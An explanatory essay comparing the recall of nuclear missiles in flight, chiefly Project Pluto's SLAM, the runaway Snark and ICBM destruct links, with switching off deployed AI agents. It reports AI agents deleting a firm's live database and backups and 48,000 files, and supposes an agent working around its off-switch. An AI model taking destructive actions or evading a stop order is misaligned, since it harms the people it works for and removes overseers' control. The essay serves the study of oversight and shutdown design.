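# Recalling a Weapon in Flight and Switching Off a Deployed AI System: What Project Pluto Suggests

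## What does it mean to recall a weapon or switch off an AI system?

The United States can deliver nuclear weapons by bomber, by land-based intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) and by submarine-launched missile. Only the bomber can turn back. Its crew has a radio and usually hours of flying ahead, so a government can cancel a strike it has already ordered. *Pros and Cons of Bombers, Missiles, and Submarines*, by Reif, Sharp and Bansak, lists this among the bomber's advantages. An ICBM's engines burn for a few minutes, then it coasts through space, and it can strike within half an hour of launch, according to the US Department of Defense's *Nuclear Delivery Systems*. The US Air Force doctrine document *Nuclear Operations* (1998) lists among the ICBM's shortcomings that nobody can recall or destroy one after launch. The ICBM is therefore a poor tool for posturing, because a government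 cannot launch one as a threat and then withdraw it, as it can with a bomber.

Cruise missiles fall somewhere between the two. A cruise missile flies under power and steers all the way, like an aircraft without a crew, so a radio order could in principle change what it does. Project Pluto, an American programme from 1957 to 1964, developed a nuclear reactor to power such a missile, and its promoters advertised that commanders could call the missile off after launch.

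A similar problem now arises with software. Companies give long tasks to AI systems that act without step-by-step instructions, and sometimes a person needs to stop one halfway. *Recall* means an order, sent after launch or deployment, that makes a system abandon its mission, whether or not the system returns. An *off-switch* is any means by which an authorised person can halt a running AI system. Off-switch is the broader term because it includes measures other than orders, such as cutting the power to a computer, which works whatever the software does. Nobody can do the equivalent to a missile over the ocean.

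### What happens to the machine

A recalled bomber returns to base. People have used "recall" more loosely for weapons without a crew, where it can mean that the weapon returns to base, diverts, disarms or destroys itself.

Return is the rarest of these for a missile. The Snark, built by Northrop in the 1950s, was the first American long-range cruise missile, and the company designed some early test models to come back. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Day They Lost the Snark* (2004) reports that Northrop launched 11 "recoverable" Snarks in 1954 and 1955 and recovered none. A later one, fitted with skids, landed on a runway at Cape Canaveral.

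The other possibilities appear together in a paper by Sherman Frankel, a physicist at the University of Pennsylvania who wanted nuclear powers to be able to stop their own missiles after a mistaken launch. Frankel (1990), in *Aborting Unauthorized Launches of Nuclear-armed Ballistic Missiles through Postlaunch Destruction*, proposed that a message to a cruise missile's onboard computer could disarm the warhead, or send the missile to an uninhabited place such as the open ocean or the North Pole, or simply make it crash or blow up. (A radio order that blows up or disables a missile in flight has its own name, *command destruct*, and safety officers at test ranges have long had the button for it.)

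Frankel agreed that disarming a missile in flight would be the cheapest and technically simplest option, but it isn't enough on its own. The target country would see the missile coming without knowing that the warhead had been disarmed, and might fire back before it landed. Frankel therefore wanted the target country to be able to see that the danger had passed. For example, a diverted cruise missile might climb to where radar could detect it more easily and broadcast its change of course. Even an explosion might not convince the target country, since a government could stage one that left the warhead intact.

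When these outcomes work, they all leave the machine in a *safe end state*, in which it does no further harm. The United States and the Soviet Union included a similar requirement in a 1971 agreement on nuclear accidents, which Frankel quotes. A country whose weapon has gone astray must try to "render harmless or destroy such weapon without its causing damage". Avoiding damage is the demanding part, and it applies just as well to software. If an operator halts an AI system while it is moving a company's records from one database to another, the records may be complete in neither place.

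### The chain behind a stop order

Frankel broke the job of stopping a missile into five steps: detect the unauthorised launch, relay the news to a control centre, decide to abort, relay the destruct signal to the missile, and keep other countries informed as events unfold. His list is the model for a more general chain, though it needs some changes to fit machines that carry no warhead. Relaying the news can count as part of noticing. Informing other countries matters only where an outsider might react. The machine's own part, which Frankel treated under the design of the missile, needs separate links, because orders can fail there too. The chain then runs:

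1. Someone notices the error.
2. Someone with authority decides to stop the machine.
3. The order goes out.
4. The machine accepts the order.
5. The machine reaches a safe end state.

None of the links is trivial. Noticing a launch is difficult because a cruise missile gives off too little heat for early-warning satellites to detect, so Frankel suggested a small transmitter on board to announce it. Frankel argued that the decision to destroy a missile must rest with the people who can authorise a launch, because only they can say which launches are unauthorised. In practice, this means finding and briefing a president while the missile flies. Frankel accepted that detecting a launch, judging whether it was lawful and carrying out the order could easily take longer than the few minutes in which the engines burn.

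One Snark flight shows how a single failure can make the rest of a system for stopping a missile useless. On 5 December 1956, a Snark missile took off from Cape Canaveral to fly to the area around Puerto Rico and back. Radar showed it drifting eight miles to the right for every hundred flown, and it stopped responding to steering commands. When it reached the Bahamas, the range safety officer there had instructions to end the flight, but the destruct signals had no effect. Crews at stations farther along the range also tried and failed. On St Lucia, the last station with a radar track, four technicians took turns sending the signal. Fighters took off from Puerto Rico too late to catch the missile, which disappeared off the coast of Venezuela on a course for the Amazon.

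The cause was a drop in voltage, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's account of the Air Force's own analysis. The missile's electrical supply had fallen below the level needed to switch the destruct system to its emergency battery. People had seen the error, an officer had the authority to act, and one station after another had sent the order, but the missile could not carry it out. Extra transmitters would not have helped, because their signals would have gone to the same unpowered system. Later Snarks had a second power supply line.

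The range crews had enough time, since the missile probably had fuel for about 2,450 miles, or more than four hours at its speed. In other cases, the difficulty is time. All five links together must take less time than remains before the harm. For an ICBM, that is half an hour at most, and for an AI system it can be far less. In April 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* (2026), an AI system working on a routine task for PocketOS, a firm that serves car-rental businesses, deleted the firm's live database and the backups stored with it through one request to the firm's cloud provider. Fadilpašić (2026), in *'I broke something'*, reported a case from later that year in which another system deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds.

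No stop procedure that involves a person can be completed in nine seconds. In the PocketOS case, stopping the AI system after it had sent the request would probably have changed nothing, because the provider's computers did the deleting. Preventing that kind of harm requires controls that act beforehand, such as narrower permissions or a required approval. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), written for the Australian government, similarly concludes that where failures spread faster than people can intervene, oversight has to move towards limits built into the operation. A stop order is still worth having when harm builds up over minutes or days, but it cannot be the only protection.

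### Orders that fail and orders that lie

The *control channel* is the path that orders take from the people in charge to the machine. For a missile, it might run from a command post through a satellite to an antenna on the missile. For an AI system, it might be a button on a web page, a message to the company that hosts the system, or a technician with access to the server. A *compromised channel* is one on which somebody else can block, delay, read or forge orders.

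Stopping a machine can fail in two opposite ways. In a *blocked stop*, a genuine stop order does not arrive or the machine does not carry it out. The Snark suffered a blocked stop with no enemy involved. In a *forged stop*, the machine accepts a stop order that no authorised person sent. Frankel expected every military reader to raise the worry that an enemy might learn the destruct code and use it to bring down deliberately launched missiles.

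Protecting a machine against missing a real stop signal tends to make it more vulnerable to false ones, and vice versa. A machine that obeys any stop signal, from anyone, at any time, will rarely miss a real one, but anyone who can imitate the signal can stop it. Frankel would have had the missile listen for its code only briefly, which would give an enemy few chances to guess the code but also give the owner little time to send it. The right balance depends on which mistake is worse. An AI system that drafts advertisements can safely stop on slight grounds, but one that helps run a power grid can't, because an attacker who could halt it at will could use that ability as a weapon.

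A machine's *default on silence* is what it does when it receives no order, true or false. A ballistic missile continues to its target, while bomber crews under the rule known as positive control abandon the mission unless they receive a valid order to proceed. The default determines how much damage a blocked stop order can do, because a machine that carries on by default keeps running whenever the channel fails.

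### What an AI agent is and where it runs

AI agents are the hardest AI systems to stop. An *AI agent* is an AI model that carries out a task over many steps by using tools, accounts or other software. In current products, the model is a large language model, which takes instructions in ordinary words and replies with text. *Inference after coding agents* (2026) quotes a common definition of such an agent as one that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". In Reid and colleagues' description of the loop, the model plans how to make progress, acts through its tools, observes the result and begins again. Ordinary software around the model, called the *harness*, turns the model's text into actions and feeds the results back to it. An agent asked to repair a program might read the code, change a line, run the tests, see one fail and try something else, perhaps for hours, with nobody watching.

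A deployed AI system often runs as several separate parts rather than as one program on one computer that can be unplugged. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a service for running the company's Claude models as agents. The service deliberately runs the model and its harness, nicknamed the "brain", separately from the "hands", the isolated environments and tools in which actions take place. A log of everything that has happened is stored outside both. If an environment fails, the model can trigger a replacement. If the harness crashes, a new one reads the log and resumes from the last recorded event.

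This is sensible engineering because it protects long pieces of work from crashes, but it also means that killing one process may only pause the agent. To stop it for good, someone has to make sure that nothing resumes the session. That person may not be the customer. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* explains that in this arrangement the customer sets the task, the tools and the limits, while Anthropic runs the agent, so the control channel passes through another company.

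### How far the comparison can go

The analogy between a missile in flight and an AI agent at work may not hold, but it has some support. In both cases, people start a machine and may then learn that they were wrong, at a point when only a message can help. Frankel saw nuclear weapons as one instance of a wider habit of asking how well a new technology performs before asking how to make it safe, a habit he traced back to steam engines. But the analogy has two obvious weak points.

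A missile has no aims of its own. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) distinguishes processes from agents: "A process executes a program; an agent pursues a goal." Code written in advance settles most of what a process does, whereas an agent makes and revises its plans as it runs. A cruise missile following a stored route is a process. When writers say that the Snark "refused" commands, they are describing a low-voltage fault. An agent, by contrast, could in principle treat a stop order as an obstacle to finishing its task and look for a way around it. Reid and colleagues caution that words such as "planning" describe patterns of behaviour and do not imply human-like intent. The caution is fair, but if a system works around its off-switch, the stop fails whether or not the system had such intent.

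A missile also cannot copy itself, whereas one agent specification can run as many separate instances, each with its own working memory. Commercial coding agents already start helper agents to handle parts of a job in parallel, and in Anthropic's service, adding more "brains" only requires starting more harnesses. This copying is by design and less extreme than an agent spreading on its own initiative, but it already changes the chain, because the stop order has to reach every instance and the sender has to know how many there are.

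## Was the Project Pluto missile required to be recallable, and how would recall have worked?

The Project Pluto missile never flew, so information about its recall comes from plans, advocacy and histories written decades later. A July 1964 article lists recall among the missile's advantages. No document found so far lists recall as a requirement, and when the article appeared, the Defense Department had issued no formal requirement for the missile itself.

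### The missile and its engine

The Air Force called the weapon SLAM (Supersonic Low-Altitude Missile). Project Pluto was the effort to build its reactor at what is now the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, but people also called the missile "Pluto". According to Herken (1990), in *The Flying Crowbar*, planners feared that the Soviet Union was ahead in missile defence, and they wanted a weapon that could fly beneath Soviet defences.

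An ordinary ramjet is a tube with no compressor. The vehicle's own speed forces air in at the front, burning fuel heats the air, and the air expands and rushes out of the back. In SLAM, a nuclear reactor would have heated the air as it flowed straight through. The reactor's operating temperature was 2,500 degrees Fahrenheit (about 1,370 °C), according to the Nevada National Security Site (2023). Even high-temperature alloys lose their strength at that temperature, so the core consisted of some 500,000 pencil-shaped ceramic pieces. At the Nevada site, the laboratory ran a first reactor for a few seconds in May 1961 and a full-size one at full power for five minutes in May 1964. Both stayed on the ground, mounted on railway cars.

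Designers never settled the missile's final form. *Vought SLAM (Pluto)* (Parsch, 2003) describes one proposed version that was 27 metres long, weighed 27.5 tonnes and carried up to 26 thermonuclear bombs. It had no wings, because at three times the speed of sound (Mach 3) the body alone produces enough lift. It had very little radiation shielding, because nobody would be aboard. Both choices saved weight but made the missile harder to bring back.

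### The mission, step by step

According to Parsch, who describes the mission in the most detail, solid-fuel rockets would have launched SLAM, probably from a hardened shelter, and accelerated it to the speed a ramjet needs to work. Herken says the reactor would start up only after the missile had reached cruising height and left populated areas.

SLAM would then have cruised towards the general area of its targets at around Mach 4 and an altitude of about 10,700 metres. On the way, it could have loitered at a *fail-safe point*, which a bomber or missile may not pass without a further order. According to Parsch, it would have received an order there to either abort or continue.

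After an order to continue, the missile would have descended near the enemy's air defences to about 300 metres and flown the rest of the way at Mach 3 or more. It would have steered by an inertial system, which works out the missile's position from its movements and drifts as small errors build up. To correct the drift, the airframe's designer, Vought, developed a method now known as TERCOM, or terrain contour matching. According to the company history *SLAM*, the missile would carry a stored grid of ground elevations along its route. A radar would measure the ground below, and the computer would find where the two matched. Over each target, the missile would have thrown a bomb upwards, giving itself a few seconds to get clear during the bomb's arc, and then flown on to the next.

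### The evidence for recall

The clearest statement that commanders could have recalled SLAM is in *Pluto* (Butz, 1964), an article in what is now Air & Space Forces Magazine. Butz, the magazine's technical editor, praises the missile's payload and accuracy, then adds that it has "aircraft-type advantages" because commanders could recall or reassign it after launch. The article has only one sentence on this and a later remark about sinking the missile. Butz does not explain who would send the order, what radio link would carry it, or how the missile would authenticate it.

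Butz was also arguing for the project. His article calls its research record "virtually spotless" and appeared just as Congress was about to cut off the money, so he had every reason to mention an advantage that ballistic missiles lacked. Still, the claim had some engineering behind it, and the designers clearly expected to communicate with the missile in flight. Butz reports that engineers had already developed all the electronic components for its communication system, and a diagram in the article shows a small shield protecting the communications equipment from the reactor.

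The other explicit description of recall is Parsch's, which includes an abort order, but it dates from nearly forty years later, and Herken's article, one of Parsch's main listed sources, doesn't mention one. Herken describes the missile circling over the ocean until somebody orders it "down to the deck". The Nevada National Security Site similarly describes it cruising until an order sends it to its target. Chapman University's web history, *Project Pluto*, does mention recall by radio but gives no source.

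The two accounts of an order to attack are weaker evidence for recall than they may seem, because a missile that needs an order to attack may have no way to act on an order to give up. Recall requires a second message and a plan for what the missile does when it receives it. If no attack order came, a missile without recall might circle until something broke and then come down wherever it was.

No requirement that the missile be recallable has been found so far. Herken mentions none, and neither do the pages of Vought's history that deal with the missile's guidance, reactor and cancellation. A limited search of congressional hearings also found nothing. These results are only moderate evidence that no requirement existed, because much of the paperwork was secret. Theodore Merkle, the physicist who led the project, opened his unclassified paper *The Nuclear Ramjet Propulsion System* (1959)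 by warning that all the current research was classified, and joked that the rules prevented him from even saying whether the paper's conjectures were true. If the Air Force ever wrote a specification that included recall, it may still be in an archive.

A better reason to doubt that recall was a formal requirement is that the weapon had no formal requirement at all. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported in July 1964 that most congressmen who knew the programme were highly critical of the Defense Department for not producing one. Representative Melvin Price replied, in effect, that the department had a requirement whether or not it used the word, since it had told Congress year after year that it needed a low-altitude supersonic aircraft, "manned or unmanned". That description covers altitude and speed but not recall. An Air Force study contract could still have asked for recall, but nobody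 has shown that any customer did. On present evidence, recall was a feature that the missile's promoters advertised, and it was possible because the missile was steerable and slow enough to be called back.

### Orders after the fail-safe point

Butz writes that recall was possible "after a flight has been initiated" but gives no cutoff. Parsch places the choice between aborting and continuing at the fail-safe point and mentions no later order. One popular description says the missile accepted radio commands only up to that point, again without citing a source. These accounts therefore don't establish whether SLAM could accept an order during its low-level run.

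A recall order would have been difficult to deliver late in the flight, because most radio links need a roughly straight line between the two antennas and the curve of the Earth soon blocks the path to anything flying low. A ground station can reach an aircraft at 10,700 metres from a little over 400 kilometres away, but the range falls to about 70 kilometres if the aircraft is at 300 metres. To reach SLAM deep inside the Soviet Union, commanders would have needed a satellite, a relay aircraft or shortwave radio. Shortwave signals travel beyond the horizon by bouncing off the upper atmosphere, but nuclear explosions can black them out.

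They would also have had little time. At 2,300 miles per hour, Butz's figure for low-level flight, the missile would have reached a target 1,000 kilometres inside the border 16 minutes after crossing it, less time than an ICBM can take to arrive. Once the missile had started attacking its targets, a recall order could have spared only those it had not yet reached.

TERCOM would also have limited the promised "alternate assignments," because it can correct the missile's course only over ground whose elevations are already in its memory. Commanders could have picked from routes stored before launch, but sending the missile anywhere else would have meant transmitting a new map or accepting worse aim. TERCOM also doesn't work over water, which has no contours to match. A missile circling over the ocean would have had only its inertial system, and its position error would have grown the longer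 it circled.

### What a recalled missile would have done

Butz calls SLAM "a throw-away unit" that would end its flight either in an enemy target or on the sea bottom, on a command from its base. There were no plans to land and reuse one, even after a recall.

Merkle's paper explains one reason. Control rods can stop a reactor's chain reaction quickly, and those in the full-size test reactor could do it in 1.5 seconds. But the fragments of split uranium atoms are themselves radioactive and go on producing heat that no control can switch off. Merkle put this after-heat at "the order of megawatts" immediately after shutdown, falling rapidly from there. A standard approximation, the Way–Wigner formula, gives a fuller picture:

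P / P₀ = 0.062 × [t^(−0.2) − (t + T)^(−0.2)]

Here P₀ is the power at which the reactor was running, P is the heat it still gives off, T is how long it ran, and t is the time since shutdown, both in seconds. After running for a day, a 490-megawatt reactor, the size Merkle used as an illustration, still produces about 16 megawatts ten seconds after shutdown and nearly 3 megawatts an hour later.

In flight, the air rushing through the engine carries this heat away. The Nevada site had to supply about a ton of air every second to reproduce this airflow on the ground. A missile on a runway would have no such airflow, and Merkle noted that anyone who wanted to land or recover a ramjet missile would have to provide special cooling. After the five-minute test in 1964, the crew kept air flowing through the reactor for another two minutes, even though it had built up far less radioactive material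 than a reactor would have after flying all day.

Besides the cooling problem, SLAM could not have slowed down for an ordinary landing. A missile without wings depends on speed to stay up, and according to Butz the engine had to run at around Mach 3 to work properly. Nobody could have approached the missile afterwards, either. In Nevada, the laboratory built an automated railway nearly two miles long to carry its test reactors to a building where staff dismantled them by remote control. An airbase would have needed something similar for each returning missile.

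Shutting down the reactor would have been a poor way to recall the missile, even over open water. Merkle explained that the core stored so much heat that the power reaching the air would change slowly, however fast the reactor itself responded. The missile would therefore have kept some thrust for a while after a shutdown. It would have been more practical to order the autopilot to dive the missile into deep water.

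Sinking a missile counts as recall, but it is doubtful that a missile on the seabed is safe. The wreck would have included a reactor with about 60 kilograms of uranium, judging by the critical mass given in Vought's history *SLAM*, and presumably the bombs. A missile recalled from its fail-safe point would still have had all its bombs on board, and none of these accounts explains what was to happen to them. Extra hours at the fail-safe point would have given leaders more time to change their minds, but would also have made the sunken reactor more radioactive. By Merkle's rule of thumb, a reactor splits about one gram of uranium for each megawatt it produces for a day, so a 490-megawatt reactor makes roughly half a kilogram of radioactive fragments every 24 hours.

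### How long commanders would have had

Popular accounts exaggerate how long SLAM could have waited for orders. MiGFlug's *The Doomsday Missile That Flew on a Reactor* describes it as able to loiter for weeks, and Chapman University's history describes it as able to operate indefinitely. Sources closer to the engineering give hours or days.

| Source | Basis of the figure | Time in the air |
|---|---|---|
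| Merkle | Life of a ramjet reactor | A few hours to a few days |
| Butz | Intended operating life | About 24 hours |
| Parsch | Over 100,000 km at Mach 4, high altitude | About 24 hours or more |
| Parsch | 182,000 km at Mach 4.2, 9,000 m | About 40 hours |
| Parsch | 21,300 km at Mach 3.5, 300 m | About 5 hours |
| *SLAM* | Lifetime required of the electronics | A few hours |

Parsch gives distances and speeds, from which we can calculate flight times. Sound travels at about 1,070 kilometres per hour in the thin, cold air at SLAM's cruising height, so Mach 4 is about 4,270 kilometres per hour. At that speed, flying 100,000 kilometres takes a little over 23 hours, which agrees well with Butz. A week of loitering at the same speed would mean flying more than 700,000 kilometres.

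SLAM's other parts would have failed before its fuel ran out, so the idea that it could fly for weeks probably comes from thinking only about fuel. Merkle calculated that a 490-megawatt reactor loaded with 50 kilograms of uranium would burn about 1% of it per day, so the fuel could last for many days. But each splitting atom damages the material around it. In ordinary power reactors, that damage could end a part's useful life after a few percent of the uranium had burned, which would take a few days at 1% a day. Merkle hoped that SLAM's reactor would run hot enough to repair some of the damage during flight. Butz expected radiation and heat to begin wearing down the missile's other systems after a day or so.

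A normal mission would have been far shorter than the maximum. Merkle expected a typical one to produce somewhat less than 100 grams of radioactive fragments, and a 490-megawatt reactor makes that much in just under five hours. If Butz's figure of 24 hours was realistic, the missile could have spent most of a day waiting.

How long the missile could have cruised and waited at height depends on the length of its low-level run, because thick air near the ground wears it out much faster. Parsch gives it a life of 40 hours at height or 5 hours near the ground. If wear simply adds up, a two-hour low-level run of about 8,500 kilometres would use two-fifths of the missile's life, leaving 24 hours for the cruise and the wait. Butz was more optimistic and thought an airframe could survive 24 hours of low flight.

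A day would have been more than enough time to find the president, check a doubtful radar report, talk to Moscow and issue a stop order. That time was available only before the missile left its fail-safe point.

### The runaway test missile and the end of the project

A flight test would have been the first real trial of any order to SLAM to stop, and nobody could say what would happen if the order failed. Jim Hadley, a physicist who worked on the project, asked Herken how anyone could convince the public that the missile would not get away and fly low through Las Vegas or Los Angeles, and admitted that there was no way to guarantee it. One proposal was to fly the missile on a long tether in Nevada. A more serious plan was to fly it in figure eights near Wake Island, an American territory in the Pacific, and then sink it in 20,000 feet of water. *SLAM* also places the test flights over the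 north-west Pacific, ending in deep water near an area already used for nuclear weapons tests.

Every successful test and every recalled weapon was therefore meant to end in ditching, which had to work each time. The Snark that vanished in 1956, after low voltage disabled its destruct system, had fuel for only a few hours. A SLAM with the same fault at high altitude could have circled the world twice, and blowing it up would have scattered its reactor.

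The Pacific would also have been the easiest place to stop a SLAM, with no enemy to jam the signal, a route known in advance, and crews standing by to send the order. If the engineers couldn't promise to stop the missile there, Butz's claim that commanders could recall it in a war was at best untested. Parsch concludes that nobody ever found a satisfactory way to deal with a runaway test missile. By Herken's account, even a successful series of tests would have left scores of radioactive missiles on the ocean floor, and that prospect made people hesitate.

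Herken describes the flight-test problem as the final reason the project ended, but there were many others. The Air Force was already deploying Atlas and Titan ballistic missiles, which would reach their targets hours sooner, and critics said that SLAM stood for "slow, low, and messy". The Navy lost interest once its submarine-launched Polaris missile had proved successful. Estimates of the price per missile range from Butz's $5 million or less to Herken's $50 million.

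SLAM would also have had to fly low over America's allies on its way to the Soviet Union. How much harm that would have done is disputed. Merkle maintained that the reactor would pass too quickly to cause problems for people below, even at very low altitude, and that a mission would release only a few grams of radioactive material over thousands of miles. Herken wrote that the missile would have roasted chickens in the barnyard. The expected noise on the ground was 150 decibels. According to Vought's history *SLAM*, by 1964 people were rejecting the release of radioactive material anywhere, and the Defense and State Departments ended the programme as "too provocative". Many believed that if the United States deployed a weapon with no known defence against it, the Soviet Union would have to build one too.

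The immediate pressure to cancel Project Pluto came from Congress. The Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the project jointly with the Air Force, asked for $8 million for the 1965 budget year. The committee that oversaw atomic energy cut $1.5 million, hoping to force a decision on flight tests, which would have cost between $200 million and $500 million. The House Appropriations Committee saw no reason to pay for more work, since the full-power run in May had shown that the reactor worked and there was no military requirement for it. It cut another $5.5 million and left $1 million for mothballing. The government cancelled the project on 1 July 1964, while Butz's article was in the magazine's current issue. The project had cost $260 million. Neither Herken, Parsch nor Vought's history gives recall as a reason for the decision.

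### Burevestnik

Russia has since flown the kind of missile that the United States gave up. President Vladimir Putin announced the nuclear-powered cruise missile Burevestnik ("storm petrel") in 2018. Valery Gerasimov, chief of Russia's General Staff, reported to Putin that one had flown 14,000 kilometres in about 15 hours on 21 October 2025. That is an average of roughly 930 kilometres per hour, about as fast as an airliner and less than a quarter of SLAM's planned cruising speed.

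Gerasimov's public report covered distance, endurance and manoeuvres but did not describe any means of recall, and no public description of one has been found elsewhere. A missile that can stay up for 15 hours has time to receive an order, but its endurance doesn't show that its designers gave it a receiver or a plan for aborting.

An earlier accident raises doubts about whether the seabed is a safe place to leave such a missile. On 8 August 2019, an explosion near Nyonoksa, a naval test site on the White Sea, killed at least five employees of Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear company. Rosatom said they had been working on an isotope power source for a liquid-fuelled engine. But two months later, Thomas DiNanno of the US State Department told a United Nations committee that the United States had determined that a nuclear reaction took place while the Russians were recovering a nuclear-powered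 cruise missile, which had lain on the seabed since a failed test early in 2018. If that is right, the missile could still kill people more than a year after it stopped flying.

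## Why can a nuclear ballistic missile not be stopped after launch?

A nuclear-armed ICBM can't be stopped after launch mainly because of a policy choice. Project Pluto's missile might have waited most of a day for orders, whereas an ICBM can't be brought home because its engines are off for most of its half-hour flight. But a radio order could blow up an ICBM or disarm its warhead, and the ICBMs that the US Air Force fires in tests carry equipment to respond to such an order. Armed ICBMs don't carry it because the officers responsible for them feared that an enemy would learn to send the order too.

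### What an order could do during the flight

An American ICBM flies for about 30 minutes, and its motors burn for the first three (Congressional Research Service, 2026). *Disabling a Nuclear Weapon in Midflight* (Allen and Levin, 2024), an article in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, puts this *boost phase* at five minutes. The missile then coasts through space on an arc set by its speed and direction when the motors stopped. In the last minute or so, the *re-entry vehicle*, a heat-resistant shell around the warhead, falls through the atmosphere.

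| Phase | Length | Can a radio order get through? | What the order could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boost | 3 to 5 minutes | Yes, from the ground, a ship or a satellite | Blow up the missile or send it off into space |
| Coasting | 20 to 25 minutes | Yes, from the ground or a satellite | Disarm or destroy the warhead |
| Re-entry and descent | About 1 minute | Only in the last few seconds, probably by satellite | Disarm the warhead |

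The best time to destroy a missile is during boost, when it is still in one piece and has not yet appeared on the target country's radar. This is also the least realistic time, because people would probably still be working out what had happened. Most aborts would therefore have to happen while the missile coasts. By then, a missile with several warheads has released them on separate paths, so each re-entry vehicle would need its own antenna and receiver. During re-entry, hot gas around each vehicle blocks radio signals until just before the end of the flight.

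Frankel considered two ways of destroying a coasting warhead. An ordinary explosive charge could break up the re-entry vehicle with enough force for the other side's radar to detect. Or the warhead could explode at a deliberately low nuclear yield near the top of its arc, and satellites would detect the X-rays. The nuclear explosion would prove that the weapon was gone, which an ordinary explosion can't do. But it would also be alarming, because a government that had just learned of a mistaken launch would then detect a nuclear explosion in space.

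Physics therefore rules out a return flight and blocks communication for most of the last minute, but it leaves more than 20 minutes in which an order could work. Cruise missiles are even stronger evidence that policy is the obstacle. According to Allen and Levin, nobody can recall or deactivate today's nuclear cruise missiles either, although they can steer throughout their flight. Frankel noted that they take hours to reach their targets, and expected that adding a destruct link would reduce their range only slightly and require far less redesign than adding one to a ballistic missile's warheads.

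### Test missiles obey a destruct order

The Minuteman III is the only type of ICBM that the United States deploys. Just after midnight on 1 November 2023, an unarmed one went wrong over the Pacific after taking off from Vandenberg Space Force Base in California. Space Launch Delta 30, a Space Force unit, commanded it to destroy itself, according to The War Zone's *Minuteman III Ballistic Missile Ordered To Destroy Itself During Test Launch*. Controllers had also ended Minuteman flights in 2018 and July 2011. A safety officer quoted in *Air Force Destroys Ballistic Missile After Launch Failure* said of the 2011 flight that "established parameters were exceeded and controllers sent destruct commands".

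The destruct equipment is simple, consisting of a radio receiver and explosives on the airframe. Range officers used the same method to destroy the space shuttle Challenger's boosters after the shuttle broke up in 1986. Some rockets can also end their own flights without an order. These cases show that the United States can build a destruct link for a large missile and that crews will use it, but not that anyone could destroy a warhead halfway to Russia. Test controllers know the launch time in advance, track the missile on radar from the start, and have no enemy trying to impersonate them.

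### The fear of a stolen code

Officials understood early on that bombers could be recalled and missiles could not. Around 1960, analysts for the National Security Council, which advises the president, considered whether the United States should fire its missiles as soon as its sensors reported an attack. In their study, since declassified (National Security Archive, 2019), they counted recall as an important advantage of bombers and doubted that American doctrine would allow anyone to launch "irrecallable" missiles on a warning alone. They favored caution about launching, because a new radar system would give only 15 minutes' notice and might be wrong.

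According to Eric Schlosser's book *Command and Control*, the Strategic Air Command, which ran America's bombers and ICBMs, refused to put destruct mechanisms on operational missiles because the Soviets might find a way to detonate them all in flight. General Thomas Power, who headed the command from 1957 to 1964, warned of a "fail-disable potential" that would let agents turn the missiles into duds. Allen and Levin take this remark from Schlosser's book and present it as an objection to any recall or self-destruct mechanism. The few words they quote describe the danger but not the device, so Power may have had something narrower in mind.

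An enemy with a stolen code could bring down all the missiles at once, whereas one that relies on interceptors has to hit them one at a time, and some will get through. The theft could also do damage without a war. A country that believed it held the codes might take risks it would otherwise avoid, and a country that suspected it had lost them could no longer be sure that its threats were credible.

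The same command disliked any safeguard that might get in the way of a launch. A former Minuteman launch officer, quoted in *How likely is a failure of nuclear deterrence*, recalled that the command set the code on the missiles' electronic locks to all zeros and told crews to check that nobody had changed it. The Air Force has disputed this story. If it is true, commanders worried much less about an unauthorised launch than about missiles failing to launch when ordered.

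Others in government thought the balance was still undecided. Before the Minuteman entered service, a committee of scientists and officials under the engineer James Fletcher examined it. The U.S. Air Force's *Report on Minuteman Flexibility and Safety Study Group* (1961) called the "proper balance between safety and utilization" a fundamental question that nobody had yet answered. The committee recommended a way to interrupt a salvo partway through, in case word came that the war plan was wrong or that the first missile or two had been launched by mistake. This would have kept the remaining missiles in their silos but would not have stopped those already in the air.

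### The 1971 Accidents Agreement

Ten years later, the United States made a promise that is hard to reconcile with having missiles it cannot stop. Under Article 2 of the 1971 agreement with the Soviet Union on nuclear accidents, each country must notify the other at once of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might lead to a nuclear explosion and a risk of war. The country that owns the weapon must also "immediately make every effort" to render it harmless or destroy it.

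Frankel pointed out that once a missile is flying, its owner has no way to do the second of these things. Frankel also found no sign that the government had considered one. Searches of archives at the Air Force, the research organisation RAND and several defence contractors turned up no official study of control after launch, and former officials, including two secretaries of defence, knew of none.

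It is less clear whether the United States is breaking the agreement. Frankel thought the intent of Article 2 was plain, but the text only requires effort. Gerard Smith, the chief American negotiator, later described the duty as one of making "every feasible effort". A government that never built a destruct link could argue that destroying a missile in flight was not feasible. That defence would be morally weak, because the government itself chose not to build the link.

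### Frankel's design

Frankel's 1990 paper describes a destruct link meant to withstand objections like Power's. Its name, *destructive action link*, is modelled on the *permissive action link*, an electronic lock that keeps a nuclear weapon unusable until someone enters a code.

The system first has to detect a launch. Radar at the missile field, sensors beside each silo or special circuits in the launch control centre could detect an ICBM launch. Early-warning satellites would also detect the missile's exhaust, as they do for Russian launches, and Frankel understood that news of a Soviet launch reached American command centres in less than a minute. Satellites or the radars of other ships could detect launches from submarines. A cruise missile would have to transmit a signal that it had been launched, but it could delay the signal to avoid revealing where it came from.

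Under Frankel's rule, whoever had the authority to launch a missile would also have the authority to abort it. If a president delegated the right to launch in a crisis, the right to abort would pass to the same level of command. Below that level, different people would handle launching and destroying, so a crew that fired without orders would not also control the means of stopping the missile. Knight-Boyle explains in *All the King's Weapons* that only the president may order the use of nuclear weapons in the United States, under a policy that dates from 1948. The rule would therefore let a president reverse a mistake or stop a rogue crew, but it would give nobody the power to stop a missile that a reckless president wanted to fire.

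#### Guessing the code

The order would be a random number of 32 binary digits, with an identical copy inside the missile. Frankel preferred this to an encrypted sentence such as "destroy the weapon" because intercepting one random number would not help codebreakers work out the next, as it can with encrypted sentences.

There are 2³², or about 4.3 billion, possible codes. If the missile accepts only 100 attempts, the chance of guessing correctly is about one in 43 million. Even without a limit, a slow receiver would protect the missile quite well. Frankel assumes a rate of 160 digits, or five codes, a second, so an enemy transmitting for ten minutes could try only 3,000 codes and would have about one chance in 1.4 million.

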